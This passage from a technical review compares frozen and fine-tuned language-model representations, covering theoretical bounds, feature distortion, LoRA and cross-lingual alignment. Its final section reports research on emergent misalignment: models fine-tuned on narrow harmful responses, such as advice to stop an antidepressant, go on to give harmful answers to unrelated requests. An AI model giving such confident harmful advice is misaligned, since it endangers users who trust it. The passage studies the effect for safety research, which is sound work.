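Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, gives a newer version of the linear-head result, which covers next-token and masked prediction in one framework. The task is labelling a token from its context. In "travelled to Jordan", many words that could replace "Jordan" are places, and their combined probability is evidence for the label "location". Leaving out constants, the bound on the head's excess error is

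$$\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{\epsilon_p}{\rho_0} + D^4 + \delta_s\right)^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}} .$$

Here $\epsilon_p$ is the pre-training error, $\rho_0$ the least total evidence that any context provides, and $D$ an upper limit on the distance between the vectors of words favouring the same class. The exponent depends on $\beta$, which is larger when near-ties between classes are rarer. The term $\delta_s$ measures the mismatch between the evidence from word prediction and the true label probabilities. It's the closest thing in this literature to a definition of task similarity that doesn't depend on transfer scores. But computing it requires the true probabilities, which are available for an artificial language like the 48-token one in Wang's simulation but not for English.

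Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)*, show that filling in hidden parts works partly like contrastive learning. If "great" is the hidden word in two different reviews, the model has to predict it from both visible texts, which draws their vectors together. Their bound on downstream error depends on whether the visible part keeps enough information to determine the label, which favours a low masking ratio, and whether texts with the same meaning share hidden parts often enough, which favours a high one.

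On images, a measure based on this trade-off correctly identified the best masking ratio, 75%. In the text experiments of Park and colleagues, low ratios worked better for classification. This is consistent with the theory if hiding words destroys information about the label faster than hiding image patches does. The theory's proposed remedy for vectors that use too few dimensions is a penalty that spreads them apart. This penalty helped on images, but a similar one had mixed results in the text experiments.

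*Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (2025) studies a linear model in which masking helps only if the hidden features depend on the visible ones. This fits the theorem of Lee and colleagues, since a model can learn about a label from the hidden part only if the hidden and visible parts are related and the label accounts for most of that relation. The paper acknowledges that the linear model cannot represent next-token prediction.

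### A changed mask, and the tuning gain

The theorems help explain why the mask has to suit the task. If a word's label depends on later words, as entity labels often do, no weighting of a causal model's word probabilities at that position brings the loss $\tau$ near zero. This limit doesn't apply at the last position, where the model has seen the whole input, which is consistent with the small gain from removing Gemma 2's mask there.

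None of these explanations covers an attention mask that changes after pre-training. For a decoder, $\epsilon$ measures the error of predictions made from earlier words. Once "bank" can draw on the later word "eroded", its hidden state is a different function of the text, and the pre-training loss does not bound that function's error. Wang's theorem requires the head to use features computed from the same context as in pre-training. Wei and colleagues assume exact predictions from all the other words, which describes an ideal encoder. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) derives bounds for both causal and masked objectives when a model learns from examples in its input, but it does not cover a model that switches from one kind of context to the other.

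A theorem about changed masks would need to bound the new error directly. Masked next-token prediction trains the model to reduce that same error, which is consistent with the recovery of LLaMA-2's text vectors after only 1,000 steps. No method in these papers can calculate how many steps a given model should need.

The theorems also treat the network as a black box with a classification head on top. They do not cover learned attention, or bi-encoders, which have no such head.

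The formal results don't predict the tuning gain either, meaning the difference in error between a frozen and a fine-tuned representation. McNamara and Balcan give an upper bound for each error, but two upper bounds do not determine the difference. Wei and colleagues call the analysis of fine-tuning in nonlinear networks a major open question. If anything, the results for frozen features suggest that a close match shrinks the gain, which is the opposite of the 2019 claim.

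The GPT-2 experiments are a small test of this. Adding a prompt, which brings the task closer to next-word prediction, reduced the tuning gain from 3.9 to 2.9 points on film reviews and from 3.8 to 3.3 on news. On a version of the review task with five sentiment grades, it raised the gain from 1.0 to 4.1. The film-review test has only about 1,800 examples, so a one-point change there could be chance, and the three results together do not favour either direction.

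## Freezing, tuning and generalisation to new data

Nearly all the tuning gains so far were measured on test examples from the same source as the training examples. In use, a model often receives different data, such as restaurant reviews after training on film reviews. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning on images with the simplest form of feature extraction, which trains only a linear output head on the frozen model. It found that fine-tuning can help on data from the same source as the training examples and hurt on data from a different source.

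### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Suppose a pre-trained model reduces each review to one number, the count of "gripping" plus the count of "delicious". Each occurrence of either word should add 2 to the review's score, so the ideal head multiplies this number by 2. The training reviews are all about films and never contain "delicious".

| | Head | Weight of "gripping" | Weight of "delicious" | Score for "gripping" | Score for "delicious" |
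|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Head first, then full | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Training only the head gives the right score for "delicious", even though the head was trained only on film reviews. Full fine-tuning changes both the head and the weight of "gripping" until their product is 2. With very small steps, the squared weight minus the squared head stays at its starting value of 1, so training stops when the head is 1.25 and the weight is 1.60. The weight of "delicious" has not changed, so a head of 1.25 gives it too low a score.

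The general reason lies in the gradient. For features $Bx$, a head $v$ and a single example with input $x$ and label $y$, the squared loss has the gradient

$$\nabla_B\,(v^{\top}Bx - y)^2 = 2\,(v^{\top}Bx - y)\,v\,x^{\top}.$$

Every update to the feature matrix $B$ is a column vector times $x^{\top}$, where $x$ is a training input. Training therefore changes the features for inputs similar to the training data but not for directions orthogonal to it. The head then adapts to the changed features and fits the unchanged ones badly.

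In Kumar and colleagues' result, the harm comes from training the features at the same time as a head that starts out poor. It does not depend on the large early gradients from a random head that are commonly blamed, because the result holds for an infinitesimally small learning rate. In the example, the head starts at zero, so the first gradient to reach the word weights is zero.

For linear networks, Kumar and colleagues proved that the error outside the training data stays above a certain floor throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid it. The floor rises with the distance between the starting head $v_0$ and the ideal head $v_\star$, which they measure by

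$$\varphi^2 = \left|(v_0^{\top}v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^{\top}v_\star)^2\right|.$$

They also showed that as the pre-trained features approach the ideal ones, the error on such data from training only the head becomes negligible compared with the error from fine-tuning. A close match between pre-training and the task therefore favours freezing here, contrary to the 2019 claim.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images

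The resulting remedy is to train the head first on frozen features, then fine-tune the whole model. Kumar and colleagues tested it with deep networks on six image datasets and ten shifted versions of them. In one case, they trained the models on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

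| Method | Average accuracy, same source | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then full | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning scores 2.2 points higher than head-only training on familiar data but 6.9 points lower on shifted data. Three of the ten shifts account for nearly all of that loss. Head-only training leads by 24.2 points on the sketch dataset, and by 18.2 and 17.9 points on two collections of unusual images that test ImageNet classifiers. Its average lead over the other seven shifts is about 1 point, and full fine-tuning wins on the two shifts that were built to resemble the training data closely. Full fine-tuning also did better on unfamiliar data when the pre-trained features were of lower quality. Training the head first and then the whole model beat full fine-tuning more consistently, with higher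 scores on all ten shifts.

Measurements of the features only partly support the explanation. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar examples by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar examples by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the unfamiliar features moved almost as far, whereas in the linear theory some of them do not move at all. This is unsurprising, because a deep network shares most of its weights between inputs. Head-first training moved both sets of features less than a tenth as far. These measurements don't show how much of the loss comes from uneven change and how much from change of any kind.

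### Which layers change

Fine-tuning does not change language models evenly either. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, on SQuAD and on dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between words). For 5,000 tokens, they computed the similarity between every pair of hidden states in the original model and in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means that fine-tuning left the arrangement of the hidden states intact.

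Fine-tuning changed the layers near the output most. After training on MNLI, the second-to-last layer still correlated at 0.84 with the original. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) also found that the higher layers changed most, using other similarity measures and comparing attention as well as hidden states.

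Similarity scores do not measure whether the changes affect performance, so Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers and fine-tuned the rest. On MNLI, accuracy held until the freezing reached the last two layers. On SQuAD, it fell once three or fewer layers could change, and on parsing it fell with fewer layers frozen. MNLI is also the task on which BERT's gain from tuning was zero in 2019. Wu and colleagues likewise kept comparable performance with the bottom layers frozen, and saved training time. Complete freezing and complete fine-tuning are two ends of a range, and for some tasks tuning only a few layers gives most of the benefit.

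Fine-tuning mostly preserves features that the task does not need. Merchant and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden states to recover eight kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and named entities. The F1 for named entities was 96.2 before fine-tuning and fell by 0.3 to 1.0 points afterwards. Most other losses were under 2 points, and separate fine-tuning runs differed by about 0.7 points.

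Fine-tuning can still remove some of the information learned in pre-training. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) reports that after BERT had learned to label parts of speech, a task that does not require the meaning classes of words, a new classifier for those classes scored 0.735 on layer 11, a drop of 0.100. The drop was larger for classifiers trained on the original BERT and then applied to the fine-tuned states. Much of the information was still there, but in a form that the old classifiers could no longer use.

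*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that when a linear classifier can already separate the labels, fine-tuning pushes the groups of points for different labels further apart.

Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed BERT's representations of sentences from the fine-tuning dataset much more than its representations of Wikipedia sentences, as the distortion account would predict. But they did not measure accuracy on unfamiliar data. BERT was pre-trained partly on Wikipedia, so a model whose representations of Wikipedia text stay close to the originals might still do well on that text.

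### An alignment stage before the downstream task

One direct comparison of full and head-only tuning on unfamiliar text comes from research on cross-lingual transfer. Engineers sometimes add an alignment stage that trains a multilingual encoder to give translations similar vectors, hoping that a task learned in English will then work in other languages. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) tested this with XLM-R, an encoder with 270 million weights.

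They aligned it on one of four language pairs (German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh or Korean–Kazakh), using 80,000 to 100,000 sentences. The training combined up to three objectives: a sentence-level contrastive loss that pulls translated sentences together, a token-level contrastive loss that pulls each token towards the words of a translated pair, and ordinary MLM. They then trained either the whole model or only its head on English labels, and tested it in nine other languages on predicting sentence topics and part-of-speech labels.

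The scores below average the four language pairs and come from changes that the team rounded to whole points.

| Task and alignment objective | Full fine-tuning | Head only | Tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, no alignment | 88 | 72 | 16 |
| Topics, MLM | 88.3 | 71.3 | 17 |
| Topics, token-level loss | 85.3 | 58.8 | 26.5 |
| Topics, sentence-level loss | 87.8 | 84.3 | 3.5 |
| Parts of speech, no alignment | 72 | 63 | 9 |
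| Parts of speech, MLM | 72.5 | 71.5 | 1 |
| Parts of speech, token-level loss | 71.5 | 60 | 11.5 |
| Parts of speech, sentence-level loss | 73.3 | 65.3 | 8 |

This is close to the test that the comparison of ELMo and BERT lacked. The sentence-level loss, which best matches a sentence-level task, cuts the tuning gain on topics from 16 points to 3.5, while the poorly matched token-level loss raises it to 26.5. This is the opposite of the pattern the 2019 paper proposed, in which similarity increases the gain. The gain changes mainly because the frozen score changes; the fully tuned score stays within about 3 points of where it started.

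However, the level at which an objective works is only a rough guide to which tasks it will help. The token-level loss lowered the head-only score on part-of-speech labelling, even though it should suit that task. This may be because the loss draws a token's representation towards those of every word in the sentence pair, regardless of grammatical role.

To find a better predictor of transfer, Veitsman and colleagues computed the cosine between the gradients of the alignment objective and those of the downstream task. A negative cosine means that the two objectives push the weights in opposing directions. For topic classification, the cosines were 0.12 to 0.18 under the sentence-level loss alone. For part-of-speech tagging, nearly all were between −0.10 and 0.10. The researchers concluded that alignment and word labelling often compete, and that compatible gradients explain transfer better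 than similar vectors do.

The paper's results give this limited support. Adding MLM to the sentence-level loss lowered the cosine for topics to between −0.03 and 0.03, but the head-only score still rose by about 12 points, the same as without MLM. For parts of speech, MLM alone had cosines near zero and produced the largest head-only improvement.

They also concluded that head-only tuning preserves the benefits of alignment better. Head-only tuning does gain more from alignment, but it starts from a much lower base, and its average score is below that of full fine-tuning in every row of the table. Full fine-tuning may learn from the English labels much of what the sentence-level loss would have supplied.

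For the same reason, the distortion result does not carry over here. Nine unfamiliar languages are a large shift, yet without alignment, full fine-tuning beats training only the head by 16 and 9 points. Kumar and colleagues proved that freezing has an advantage only when the features are good, and XLM-R's last layer evidently does not provide good features for a linear head. The study did not test training the head first and then the whole model, so whether that remedy helps in language is still unknown.

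### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is now the usual compromise between freezing and tuning. It adds the product of two thin trained matrices to each frozen weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA .$$

The rank $r$ is the inner dimension of the product, and $\alpha$ scales the update. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 1,048,576 weights, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 16,384, or 1.6% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

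Published comparisons disagree about how much accuracy LoRA loses relative to full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Across more than 100 tasks on a small T5 model, LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA with ranks of 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, and a rank of 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. But LoRA is more sensitive to its learning rate than full fine-tuning, and few of the comparisons searched equally for the best settings for both methods.

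One experiment compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the 400-million-weight Ettin encoder and decoder, using about 29,000 chat prompts that people had marked as safe or unsafe. With conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 points on both models. When the same search set each method's learning rate on the encoder, the two methods were equivalent within a margin fixed in advance. Most conditions had 15 runs, so this is better evidence than most.

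The form of the answer mattered more. Training the LoRA model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict added 4.0 points, while training it to write a meaningless sentence of the same length added nothing. The model writes the verdict before the reason, so the reason can improve the verdict only through training.

All the trained models generalised poorly to new data. In their own domain they beat a prompted model with 8 billion parameters, but they trailed it by 8 to 23 points on prompts written to get round safety rules. They also marked 27% to 66% of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts as unsafe, against 2% to 3% for the prompted model. Because the prompted model was twenty times larger, the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size. It still shows that when LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally well on a familiar test, that result doesn't predict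 how either will do elsewhere.

LoRA sometimes outperforms both full fine-tuning and training only a head on frozen features. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026), an image model learned to recognise 394 typefaces from about 575 pictures each. LoRA reached 98.7%, while full fine-tuning reached 93.4% after 50 passes and 95.9% once it had converged. A head on frozen features scored far lower. The paper attributes full fine-tuning's worse result to overfitting, because its gap between training and validation loss widened while LoRA's stayed narrow. The features needed to change in this case, but changing them without limit was harmful even without a shift in the data.

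### Whether the 2019 advice still helps

The 2019 paper advised putting a large new network on top of a frozen model and a thin one on top of a fine-tuned model, and it recommended fine-tuning BERT on sentence pairs. The advice on frozen models has held up. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) froze the large RoBERTa and tested how good a classifier they could build on top of it. Their method places each text in 16 fill-in-the-blank prompts and reads hidden states from the top 12 layers for eight of the prompts and for the plain text. It then fits many candidate classifiers by formula, without gradient descent, and selects or averages the best ones.

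The scores are average accuracies on six datasets that played no part in designing the method.

| Method | 512 labelled examples | 8,192 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, linear head on the last layer | 63.0 | 69.5 |
| Frozen, linear head with one prompt | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| Frozen, many prompts and layers | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| LoRA | 69.6 | 73.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 70.2 | 74.3 |
| Full fine-tuning through a prompt | 71.3 | 75.2 |

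With 512 examples, ordinary fine-tuning scored 7.2 points above the simplest frozen baseline but 0.5 points below the best one. As in 2019, the size of the gain depended on how much work went into the frozen baseline. Six datasets are too few to separate methods half a point apart, and none of the prespecified tests of near-equality passed. With 8,192 examples, fine-tuning through a prompt was reliably better than the frozen method. Uddin and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from fine-tuning adapting the features themselves, but they did not test this.

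The frozen method runs the encoder 17 times for each prediction, while a fine-tuned model runs it once. However, the frozen method can use the same encoder for many tasks.

All 17 datasets in the full study contain single texts with 2 to 14 classes. The 2019 comparison had already found freezing and fine-tuning about equal on single texts, so the new results agree with it but do not test its advice on sentence pairs. For pairs, the bi-attention experiments and the work on masks still suggest checking whether the model can relate the two sentences. The claim that tuning helps more as similarity increases is of little use today in choosing between freezing and tuning, and the cross-lingual results are evidence against it. An engineer learns more from a trial with a rich frozen baseline, an equally careful search of learning rates for LoRA and full tuning, and a test set drawn from the setting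 where the model will be used.

### When later use differs from the fine-tuning data

Behaviour learned in fine-tuning can spread to other kinds of request. The relevant similarity here is between the fine-tuning data and later use, and pre-training matters only indirectly. In an extreme case, called emergent misalignment, a previously helpful and safe model that is fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful responses, such as insecure code, may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

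Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the topic of a request from the type of task by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising a text and summarising one). Each of the 12 combinations had 4,100 training examples with confident but harmful responses. For example, one response in the medical advice set tells a patient who feels well to stop taking an antidepressant without seeing a doctor.

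They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion weights on one combination at a time, using LoRA at rank 32, and tested each model on all 12. A second language model scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it is safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Its ratings matched a human's on 88% to 96% of responses, depending on the task.

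Across the three models, misbehaviour was usually most frequent when the test task matched the training task, and it varied less by topic than by task. On average, OLMo-3-7B models trained on tutoring gave misaligned responses to 62.7% of test requests, compared with 52.3% for those trained on advice, 46.7% for criticism and 24.2% for summaries. Grouped by training topic, the averages were 47.9% for finance, 46.1% for medicine and 45.5% for sport.

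These averages show that the task of the training data matters far more than its topic, but some of the difference is unrelated to similarity. A request for a summary leaves less room for a harmful answer than a request for advice. The team also accepted milder examples into the summary training sets because the stricter filter had left too few examples.

The pattern has exceptions. In a related experiment, Qwen3-14B learned from a model that had been made to misbehave on medical tutoring. It gave misaligned responses to 65.2% of medical tutoring requests. The rate fell to 45.2% when the topic changed to finance, but rose to 74.8% when the task changed to medical advice. Askin and colleagues observe that tutoring and advice transfer strongly to each other, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do. Task labels are therefore an imperfect measure of task similarity.

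For a cleaner test, the team trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on an artificial language made of symbol sequences. Five topics determined which symbols followed which, and six tasks each set a rule for choosing the answer. Every task had two valid answers, one labelled aligned and the other misaligned. The team taught the model the aligned answers for every task in every topic, then trained it for just 10 steps on misaligned answers for one task in one topic.

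Misaligned answers to that task rose by 84 to 93 points in all five topics, including one that shared almost nothing with the training topic. On the other tasks, the rise depended on the rule: 59 to 78 points for a task that also depends on counting symbols, 11 to 21 for two with different rules, and about zero for another. In a second version, where the experimenters set the similarity of tasks and topics in advance, transfer rose with both, but more steeply with task similarity.

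In the second version, when the share of misaligned answers in the pre-training data rose from 32.5% to 100%, their spread beyond the training combination roughly doubled on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%.

Further fine-tuning on good responses from almost any of the 12 combinations brought misalignment in the natural-language models close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Askin and colleagues suggest that extensive safety training before the experiment may explain why good behaviour was easier to restore than to remove.
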